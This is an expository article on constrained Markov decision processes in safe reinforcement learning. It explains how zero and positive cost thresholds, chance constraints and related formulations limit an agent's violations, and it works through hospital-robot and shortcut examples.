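# Hard and soft cost thresholds in constrained Markov decision processes

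## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, at or below a limit that the designer sets. Engineers first used the model to control communication networks. It has since become the standard way to express safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero rules out every step that incurs a cost, while a higher limit allows some.

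### States, actions and episodes

At each step, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital is in some state s, which describes where it is, what it is carrying and how full its battery is. In each state it chooses an action a, such as driving on, waiting or taking the lift. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The outcome is uncertain because the lift may come late or a corridor may be full of beds. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on the robot's earlier route. A reward function r(s,a) gives a number for each action in each state, such as a positive number for handing over a parcel.

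A policy π is the rule the robot uses to choose actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, so the choice can be random. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step.

An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state to an end. For the robot, it might be one shift. The horizon is the number of steps that count, and papers treat it differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) fixes every episode at H steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lets the length vary, because a run may stop when the agent reaches its goal. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) also ends the episode at the first breach of a safety requirement, after which the process stays in a final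 state permanently. Stopping there limits an episode to one breach, when it could otherwise contain many.

Much of the theory lets the process run forever, in which case a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. Discounting prevents this by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first three steps have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

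### The cost and the threshold

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s,a), which charges a number for taking action a in state s. Often the charge is 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else. It also adds a threshold ε, the largest expected cumulative cost that a policy may have. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list the whole model as a tuple: states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, cost, threshold, the distribution μ of starting states, and a discount factor. Wachi and colleagues allow two discount factors, γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost. The two sums are then

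$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_r^{\,t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's random choices of action. A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. A designer with several concerns can give each its own cost function and threshold without changing the theory much, but a single constraint is enough for what follows. The choice of γ_c affects how many late violations a given ε allows.

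### Why the cost stays out of the reward

The designer could instead fold safety into the reward and charge the robot a price for each violation. The difficulty is finding the price.

In a simpler version of the hospital example, each step is a full round trip from the pharmacy, and the robot chooses only whether to go through the recovery ward or the basement. The ward route is quicker and gives a reward of 10, while the basement route gives 6. Each trip through the ward disturbs patients and incurs a cost of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 for both reward and cost, always taking the ward gives a total discounted reward of 100 and a cost of 10, and always taking the basement gives a reward of 60 and no cost. If the hospital accepts a discounted cost of at most 2, the best policy takes the ward with probability 0.2 on each trip, for an expected discounted reward of 68.

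Suppose the designer instead tries to get this policy by setting a penalty λ per ward trip. A ward trip is then worth 10 − λ and a basement trip 6. If λ is below 4, the robot always takes the ward, and if λ is above 4, it never does. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two is equally good, so no penalty singles out the policy of taking the ward on one trip in five. Few real tasks switch this abruptly, but a designer who sets a penalty still has to train an agent to find out what behaviour it produces.

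OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, argues for constraints using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. The algorithm often still uses a penalty, the Lagrange multiplier λ, but the designer no longer has to guess its value.

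In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that no one can check before a training run which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer. A threshold marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reductions below it.

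A similar problem arises outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a neural network that had to lose half its parameters. Finding a penalty coefficient that achieved this took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. Their explanation is that a threshold is in the units of the quantity it limits, whereas a coefficient has meaning only relative to the objective it is weighed against. They also worry about accountability, because a developer can lower a coefficient and call it tuning, while raising a threshold openly relaxes the requirement. Their argument covers requirements that nobody may trade away, and they accept that a penalty may work better for preferences.

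A penalty that applies only when the cost exceeds the threshold acts more like a true limit. But according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for constrained learning, a smooth penalty of this kind generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient approaches infinity, and large coefficients make learning noisy and overcautious.

The designer still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can do that harm while staying under its threshold. Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. They argue that developers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a rule against striking people should carry over from one job to the next more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. They present the second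 claim as a conjecture.

### From network control to reinforcement learning

The mathematics comes from operations research, the study of how best to run systems such as queues, warehouses and telephone networks. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, recalls starting from a 1970 textbook by Derman and taking up linear programming for Markov decision processes after 1976. Early uses of the constrained version were in networks. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* mentions work by Lazar, and by Hsiao and Lazar, on sending as much traffic as possible through a network while limiting delays. In 1994 *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* set out the discounted theory for countably many states.

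Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the book nearly everyone cites, covers a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others under given bounds. This formulation has no separate reward, but papers on reinforcement learning usually turn the minimised cost into a reward to be maximised and keep the other costs as constraints.

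Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt the model. One main reason, according to Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that the classical solution requires the transition probabilities, and it was unclear what to do when the agent does not know them or when there are too many states to list. By 2018, algorithms that learn from samples had begun to address these problems, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The classical solution is still useful because it shows exactly what the threshold does.

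### The occupancy measure and the linear program

Altman's method describes a policy by where it spends its time. From here on, let reward and cost share one discount factor γ. Write p_t(s,a) for the probability that an agent with policy π is in state s at step t and chooses action a there. The normalised occupancy measure of the policy is

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

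The sum weights the probability for step t by γ^t, so later steps count for less. The factor (1−γ) makes the weights sum to one. The result is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on that state-action pair.

Reward and cost follow directly. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Multiply by γ^t, add over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

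$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in x. Neither is linear in π, in general, because a change of action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. In terms of x, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

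$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon,\\
&\sum_{a}x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s',\\
&x(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the reward, up to the constant (1−γ), which has no effect on which policy is best.

The second line is the constraint, and here the constant 1−γ does matter. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses the normalised x but omits this factor from the threshold on the right, as do Liu and colleagues. In the hospital example, the correct constraint limits the ward's share of trips to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Without the factor the limit is 2, which any share satisfies, so the robot would take the ward every time, at five times the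 permitted cost. The omission is harmless when ε = 0. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly converts a cumulative budget d into a per-step threshold of d(1−γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the measure unnormalised, so its budget needs no factor.

The third line requires the share of time in state s′, on the left, to equal the share that comes from starting there plus the discounted share that arrives from any state, including s′ itself. Without this line, the program could put the robot at the patient's bedside all day without making it drive there. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) shows that the measures that satisfy such a flow equation are exactly those of stationary policies, so searching over these measures is equivalent to searching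 over stationary policies. Together with the last line, which rules out negative shares, these equations define a polytope, a flat-sided solid, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The cost line cuts through this polytope, and ε sets the position of the cut.

Dividing x(s,a) by the total share of state s converts the solution back into a policy, π(a|s). *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the policy can choose any action in states the agent never reaches.

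The hospital program has two unknowns, and its flow equation reduces to the requirement that they sum to one. The solution is 0.2 for the ward and 0.8 for the basement. The optimal policy has to randomise, because always choosing the ward breaks the limit and always choosing the basement gives up 8 units of reward. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with the general result that a finite CMDP has an optimal stationary policy, possibly randomised. They connect randomisation with having several constraints, but in the hospital example one constraint is enough. The program also yields the Lagrange multiplier, the value that was so hard to guess. Raising ε from 2 to 3 raises the best reward from 68 to 72, so the multiplier is 4 units of reward per unit of permitted cost.

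Adding a constraint can make the best policy depend on the starting-state distribution μ, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state. This is because the limit applies to the cost averaged over starting states, and changing μ changes how much each state contributes to that average.

### Training and deployment

During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the policy based on what happens, and during deployment, people use the finished policy. The optimisation problem above constrains only the final policy, not the many policies that the algorithm tries during training.

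Whether costs during training also need a limit depends on where the training takes place. Chow and colleagues want the constraint to hold during both training and deployment, since an exploratory action can wreck a robot's hardware as easily as any other action. Kushwaha and colleagues include both phases in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, require zero cost only from the deployed policy and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no damage. A deployed policy can have zero cost even if there were any number of violations during training, so readers need to check which phase "zero cost" refers to.

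For training, Ray and colleagues propose measuring the average cost per step over the entire run. Multiplying this by the average episode length shows whether the average training episode stayed within the threshold. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same average as a steady one.

The threshold has many names, including budget, cost limit and safety limit, and nearly as many symbols. The letters can also be confusing, since Chow and colleagues use d without a subscript for the cost function and c for the quantity that the agent minimises in place of a reward.

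| Symbol | Source | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Yue and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | expected discounted cost |
| d | Kushwaha and colleagues; Berducci and Grosu | expected discounted cost |
| d | Ray and colleagues | expected undiscounted cost of an episode |
| d₀ | Chow and colleagues | expected undiscounted cost up to the terminal state |
| ξ | Wachi and colleagues | expected discounted cost over a fixed episode length |
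| b | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | expected discounted cost |
| τ | *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* | a discounted sum from below: it must be at least τ |

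## Why does a zero threshold forbid violations while a positive one permits them?

Suppose the thirty pupils in a class average zero absences over a school year. No pupil can have fewer than zero, so every pupil came every day. If the average is one, each pupil may have missed one day, or a single pupil may have missed thirty. Expected cost works the same way as long as no step has a negative cost.

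Yue and colleagues use nonnegative costs and call the constraint J_c(π) ≤ ε soft if ε is above 0 and hard if ε = 0. They say a soft constraint suits environments with stochastic dynamics, while a hard one enforces absolute limits at each decision step.

### The proof for a zero threshold

For a single episode the matter is simple. With the cost function in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), an episode's total cost is zero exactly if no state in it breaks the safety condition. The constraint, however, limits an average over all episodes. With finitely many states and actions, and with p_t(s,a) again the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and chooses a, that average is

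$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Suppose the expected discounted cost is zero. It is a sum of nonnegative terms γ_c^t·p_t(s,a)·c(s,a), so every term must be zero. If γ_c is positive, so is γ_c^t, which means p_t(s,a)·c(s,a) = 0 at every step t for every state-action pair (s,a). Any pair with a positive cost therefore has zero probability at every step. The probability of ever committing a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is zero even if the process runs forever.

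Conversely, if a policy almost surely never incurs a positive cost, every term is zero and so is the total. Hence J_c(π) = 0 exactly when the agent has zero probability of reaching a step with a positive cost.

Wagner and colleagues' Problem 1 maximises reward on condition that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is zero, and their Problem 2 replaces this condition with J_c(π) = 0. They note that any policy feasible for Problem 2 is also feasible for Problem 1. The converse also holds, so the two problems have the same feasible policies and the same optimal ones. Problem 2 is more practical because existing algorithms for expected costs apply to its standard form. Yue and colleagues write "≤ 0" instead of "= 0", which is equivalent because the cost can't be negative.

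At a zero threshold, the set of feasible policies depends only on which steps have a positive cost. It stays the same whether a collision costs 1 or 1,000, and even if a late collision counts far less than an early one.

The proof concerns the true expected cost, which experimenters can only estimate. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, computing it would require averaging over infinitely many trajectories. A policy that collides in one episode out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a collision, so a measured cost of zero doesn't prove that the true expected cost is zero.

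### Cheap episodes can pay for expensive ones

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a soft constraint with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy", which limits average use across all trajectories to 3 units. A robot that uses 1 unit in each of nine trajectories may then use 21 in the tenth. Gaurav and colleagues call the rule hard if it must hold in every trajectory. Their hard rule still lets the robot use up to 3 units each time, so it differs from the zero threshold of Yue and colleagues.

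Liu and colleagues point out that because a soft constraint limits average cost, the agent may visit a state whose cost is many times ε, as long as its chance of getting there is small enough.

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can still permit violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy its algorithm selects during learning has an expected cost within the limit. This probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and the paper states that individual trajectories can still cost more than the limit.

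### What Markov's inequality guarantees

A soft constraint does limit how often expensive episodes occur. Let C be the total cost of an episode, and choose any level k above 0. Episodes that cost at least k contribute at least k times their probability to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So k·P(C ≥ k) is at most the expected cost, which is at most ε. Dividing by k gives Markov's inequality:

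$$P(C\ge k)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{k}.$$

With an average limit of 3 units of energy, at most 10% of episodes can use 30 units or more, and at most 1% can use 300 or more. For 3 units the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit how often episodes use that much or more. A robot that uses 3.03 units in 99% of episodes and none in the rest averages 2.9997 units, so it satisfies the soft constraint even though it uses more than 3 units in almost every episode.

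If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, C is the number of violations in the episode. Setting k = 1 then shows that the probability of any violation is at most ε. Wachi and colleagues reach the same result by noting that the probability that some step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which is the expected number of unsafe steps.

The bound is exact if an episode can contain at most one violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), the agent can pass only once through the state that carries the cost. The expected undiscounted cost up to any step therefore equals the probability that the agent has become unsafe by then. In a task like this, ε = 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation.

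If violations can repeat within an episode, an expected-cost threshold of ε = 0.05 is stricter than a 5% limit on unsafe episodes. A policy that collides ten times in 5% of its episodes, and never in the others, meets the 5% limit, but its expected cost is 0.5, ten times the threshold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an expected-cost constraint can imply a limit on the probability of violation but is not equivalent to one.

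The guarantee also weakens if some violations have very small costs. Suppose a robot incurs a cost in proportion to how far it exceeds a speed limit. With ε = 0.05, it could speed slightly in every episode, incurring a cost of 0.05 each time, and still satisfy the constraint. Markov's inequality still rules out frequent serious speeding, but it puts no useful limit on how often the robot speeds by any amount.

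When ε = 0, the bound is zero for every k, however small. This proves the zero-cost result a second time without listing states and actions, so it also covers robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

### A detour and a shortcut

An agent makes one choice per episode. A detour pays 6 and never leads to a collision. A shortcut pays 10 and leads to a collision with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability q, then

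$$J_r=10q+6(1-q)=6+4q,\qquad J_c=0.1\,q.$$

The constraint 0.1q ≤ ε limits q to at most 10ε. The shortcut gives a higher return, so the best policy takes it as often as the constraint allows, and the best return is 6 + 40ε until ε reaches 0.1. For ε ≥ 0.1, the agent takes the shortcut every time and the return is 10.

| Threshold ε | Share of episodes on the shortcut | Best return | Chance of at least one collision in 1,000 episodes |
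|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 6.004 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 6.04 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.4 | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 8 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | almost 100% |

At ε = 0.05 the agent takes the shortcut half the time, earns 8 on average and collides in 5% of episodes. The shortcut alone has an expected cost of 0.1, twice the threshold, so anyone in the agent's way during a shortcut episode faces a 10% risk of collision. The agent meets the threshold only because the detour episodes bring the average down.

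Near zero, the return changes smoothly with ε, and lowering ε from 0.0001 to 0 reduces it by only 0.004 units of reward per episode. The long-run risk of collision changes much more. For any positive ε up to 0.1, the best policy collides with probability ε in each episode, so the chance of at least one collision in n independent episodes is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. However small ε is, this chance approaches 1 as n grows, whereas it stays at zero if ε = 0. A very small threshold can therefore be adequate for a robot that will run a hundred times but inadequate for a fleet that will run a billion times.

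The slope of 40 is the Lagrange multiplier of this example. Raising the threshold further never makes the slope steeper, because the best return is a concave function of ε. Suppose there is also a reckless route with a return of 11 and a collision probability of 0.3. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lets the agent move gradually from the shortcut to the reckless route, but it gains only 5 units of reward per unit of permitted cost. To see why the best return is concave, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best policies for two thresholds. This mixture has the average of their costs and returns, so the best return at the midpoint threshold is at least the average of the two returns. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses the more general fact that the best value of a linear program is concave in the numbers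 on the right-hand side of its constraints. That paper varies the distribution of starting states, but the threshold is also on the right-hand side of a constraint.

The first increase in permitted cost raises the maximum achievable reward by at least as much as any later increase of the same size. A designer who moves from a zero threshold to a small positive one may see a large gain, but shouldn't expect the next increase to add as much.

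The best return also has no jump at ε = 0 when there are finitely many states and actions, but it can have one when there are infinitely many actions. For example, an agent might have infinitely many shortcuts to choose from, each with a return of 10, where the nth leads to a collision with probability 1/n. For any positive ε, some shortcut is safe enough, so the agent can get 10. At ε = 0 none of them is, so it has to take the detour and get 6.

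### Why the soft optimum randomises

Like the hospital robot, this agent loses reward if it must always make the same choice. At ε = 0.05, that restriction forces it to take the detour and lose 2 units of reward. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) credits Ross and Altman with the general observation that this restriction can reduce reward in finite constrained problems. The loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies, according to the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

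The same post gives reasons to want a deterministic policy anyway. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and whether anyone can reproduce it. The author expects the same difficulty in autonomous driving. In the shortcut example, an operator would have to explain after a collision that a random draw had chosen the agent's route. However, a good deterministic policy is hard to find. The post proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a given set of constraints is NP-hard in general. The proof starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. It builds from the network a decision process with constraints that a deterministic policy can meet only if such a trip exists, so a fast test for feasible deterministic policies would also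 solve the round-trip problem.

With a zero threshold, the agent does not need to randomise. The designer can delete every action that has a positive cost, then every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and repeat the second step until there is nothing more to delete. Any policy that uses only the surviving actions has zero cost, so the constraint is no longer needed. The remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy if it is finite. In the example, the shortcut is deleted and the agent takes the detour.

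### Negative costs let good steps cancel bad ones

The argument above requires nonnegative costs, an assumption that Wachi and colleagues single out as important for their own theory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example without this assumption. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. Moving from left to right and staying on the right both earn a reward of 1, while staying on the left earns nothing. The constraint is that a second reward must be at least zero. If we define cost as the negative of this second reward, moving from left to right costs 1, staying on the right costs −1 and staying on the left costs 0.

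Suppose 75% of episodes start on the left and the threshold is zero. The best policy moves right from the left-hand state one time in three, so 25% of all episodes have a cost of 1. The 25% that start on the right have a cost of −1. The expected cost is therefore zero, although a quarter of episodes contain a costly step. The best policy randomises, which it would not need to do at a zero threshold if costs were nonnegative.

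Any soft constraint can be rewritten with a threshold of zero. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* starts from a discounted sum that must be at least b and subtracts (1−γ)b from each step's amount, so that the new sum must be at least zero. The hospital robot had a cost threshold of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, so the same method subtracts 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from each step's cost. A trip through the ward then costs 0.8 and a trip through the basement costs −0.2. The threshold is now zero, and the robot may still take the ward on one trip in five.

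Mestres and colleagues use a similar device to limit the probability of leaving a safe region to δ. In an episode of T+1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T+1), and the threshold is zero. The subtracted amounts add up to δ over the episode, so the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. With δ = 0.05, up to 5% of episodes may leave the safe region. A zero threshold therefore guarantees that there are no violations only if the costs can't be negative.

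### When no policy reaches zero

Even with nonnegative costs, a zero threshold may be impossible to meet because some tasks have unavoidable costs. To allow for such tasks, Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard if ε equals the minimum cost among all trajectories, which earlier work commonly sets to 0. The proof also works for their definition. If no trajectory can cost less than m and the average is m, then the excess over m is never negative and averages zero, so almost every episode costs exactly m. For example, if a robot has to cross two wet floors at a cost of 1 each, a threshold of 2 forbids any further cost. The threshold still permits those two violations, so this use of "hard" is wider than J_c(π) ≤ 0.

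The wider definition can be impossible to satisfy when the minimum trajectory cost depends on chance. Suppose the detour is closed, so the agent has to take the shortcut. Nine trips out of ten pass without a collision, so the minimum trajectory cost is still 0. But every policy has an expected cost of 0.1, so none satisfies the hard constraint. The lowest threshold any policy can meet is 0.1, and at that threshold one episode in ten still ends in a collision. Setting ε as low as possible therefore minimizes the expected cost but does not protect individual episodes.

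Gaurav and colleagues argue that hard constraints are inadequate in stochastic domains because the probability of breaking a constraint can rarely be reduced to zero. But a random environment can still have a safe policy, such as the detour in the original example. Zero is out of reach only if every available policy carries some risk, which can depend on how the designer models the noise. A normal distribution gives some probability to gusts of any strength, so a drone simulated with such gusts may have a tiny chance of hitting a wall whatever it does. If the model caps the strength of the gusts, the same drone may be able to stay safe by keeping its distance from the walls.

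If no policy has zero expected cost, a designer can set a positive threshold or seek the highest-reward policy among those with the lowest expected cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to the second solution in finite problems, provided that it doesn't require the largest possible cost reduction at every update. If zero cost is achievable, that solution is the highest-reward zero-cost policy.

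### The threshold depends on the scale of the cost

Gaurav and colleagues observe that multiplying the cost function and the threshold by the same positive number gives an equivalent constraint. For example, a collision cost of 1 with ε = 0.05 permits exactly the same policies as a collision cost of 100 with ε = 5. Readers therefore can't judge whether a system is safe from the value of ε alone. If every violation has the same cost, dividing ε by that cost gives the expected number of violations that the constraint permits, which is 0.05 per episode in both versions. With discounting, this gives a discounted number of violations.

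If violations differ in severity, the cost scale also determines how the agent may trade one kind for another. If a collision costs 10 and a scrape costs 1, the agent may swap one expected collision for ten expected scrapes without changing its expected cost. At ε = 0 the agent cannot make this trade, because both are forbidden.

Raising the cost of a collision while keeping a positive threshold fixed makes the constraint stricter, but no finite cost reduces the permitted collision rate to zero. With ε = 0.05, a collision cost of 1,000 allows an average of one collision per 20,000 episodes, and a cost of a million allows one per 20 million.

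## Can a positive threshold also be absolute?

A positive threshold in a CMDP can be absolute, just as a lift's limit of eight people applies to every trip rather than to the average trip. Whether a threshold is absolute depends on its size and on what it bounds, which may be an average over episodes, a probability, the total cost of each episode or the cost of each step. If a positive threshold applies to every episode, no episode may exceed it, but violations up to that amount are still allowed.

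### Seven ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues collect seven formulations from research on safe reinforcement learning. An episode runs from step 0 to step H. In the table, ℙ is the probability under policy π, S_unsafe is a set of unsafe states, and **1** equals 1 when the agent is in such a state and 0 otherwise. A threshold written ε_t can differ from step to step.

| Formulation | Constraint | In words |
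|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le\varepsilon$ | The average discounted cost of an episode is at most ε. |
| Expected unsafe time | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\big]\le\varepsilon$ | The average discounted number of steps in unsafe states is at most ε. |
| Joint chance | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t\big]\le\varepsilon$ | At most a share ε of episodes ever enter an unsafe state. |
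| Expected cost per step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le\varepsilon_t$ for every t | At each step, the average cost across episodes is within that step's limit. |
| Every-episode total | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon\big]=1$ | Almost surely, the episode's discounted cost is at most ε. |
| Every step, fixed limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon\big]=1$ for every t | Almost surely, no step costs more than ε. |
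| Every step, varying limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon_t\big]=1$ for every t | Almost surely, no step exceeds its own limit, such as a speed limit that changes along a road. |

If every threshold is zero, all seven formulations impose the same requirement, provided that costs are nonnegative, γ_c is positive and the unsafe states are exactly those where the agent incurs a positive cost. The previous section proved that an expected total of zero rules out every violation, and this also covers expected unsafe time, which is an expected total with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. If the average cost at a given step is zero, the cost at that step is almost surely zero. A zero limit on every episode's total rules out violations because a sum of nonnegative costs can be at most zero only if each cost is zero. The joint chance constraint and the two every-step limits rule out violations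 directly. The condition on γ_c is needed because the survey's definition allows γ_c = 0, in which case the discounted formulations would count only the first step.

Above zero, the formulations separate. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each violation costs 1, there is no discounting and every threshold is 0.5:

- The expected total allows an average of half a violation per episode.
- The joint chance constraint allows violations in half of the episodes, and in those episodes the agent may commit one at every step, for an average of five.
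- The limit on expected cost per step also allows an average of five, but it lets the agent toss a coin at each step to decide whether to commit a violation. More than 99.9% of episodes would then contain at least one.
- The every-episode total and the every-step limits allow no violations at all, because a single violation costs more than 0.5.

A positive threshold can be as strict as zero if it applies to every episode or every step and is smaller than the cost of the mildest violation. With discounting, however, a late violation may count for less than 0.5 and stay within the every-episode limit. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the every-episode limit allows one violation per episode, while the every-step limit allows all ten.

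Wachi and colleagues also show how per-step limits can express a limit on the total. Each step's limit is the remaining budget η_t, which starts at ε and follows

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

The formula divides by γ_c because later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget allows more of them. On this basis, the survey treats expected cost per step as covering the expected total and expected unsafe time, and the varying every-step limit as covering the every-episode total and the fixed every-step limit.

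Per-step limits can replace a total budget only if they may depend on what the agent has already spent. For example, if the total budget is 1 over two undiscounted steps, the agent may spend 1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or the reverse. Limits fixed in advance that allow both plans must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow the agent to spend 1 twice. An agent that must stay within its budget in every episode therefore has to keep track of its spending, and some of the methods for avoiding violations include this spending in the state.

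### Two policies with a budget of 3

Suppose one policy costs 0 in 80% of episodes and 10 in the other 20%, while a steady policy costs 3 in every episode. Of the five tests, the first four use a budget of 3 and the last uses a budget of 0. One test uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Test | 0 in 80% of episodes, 10 in 20% | Always 3 |
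|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 3 | passes, with a mean of 2 | passes, with a mean of 3 |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 3 | fails, with 20% | passes, with none |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 3 | fails, with 10 | passes, with 3 |
| No episode costs more than 3 | fails | passes |
| No episode costs anything | fails | fails |

The uneven policy has the lower mean cost, but it fails three tests that the steady policy passes. It can still be safer by another measure. If the cost counts collisions, the uneven policy has none in most episodes, while the steady policy has three in every episode. The uneven policy would satisfy a rule that at most 25% of episodes may contain a collision, which the steady policy would violate.

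*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison between two roads to a goal. One road has a lower average cost but a higher chance of a cost above 10. If a cost above 10 means a catastrophe, a limit on the average cost favors the more dangerous road.

The test with the 5% limit is a chance constraint. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it for discounted costs as

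$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

A chance constraint has two parameters, the budget d and the permitted share δ of episodes that exceed it. With d = 3 and δ = 0, it limits every episode to 3 violations, so the threshold is both positive and absolute. With d = 0 and δ = 0.05, it allows violations in up to 5% of episodes and doesn't limit the number of violations in those episodes. It forbids every violation only if both parameters are zero.

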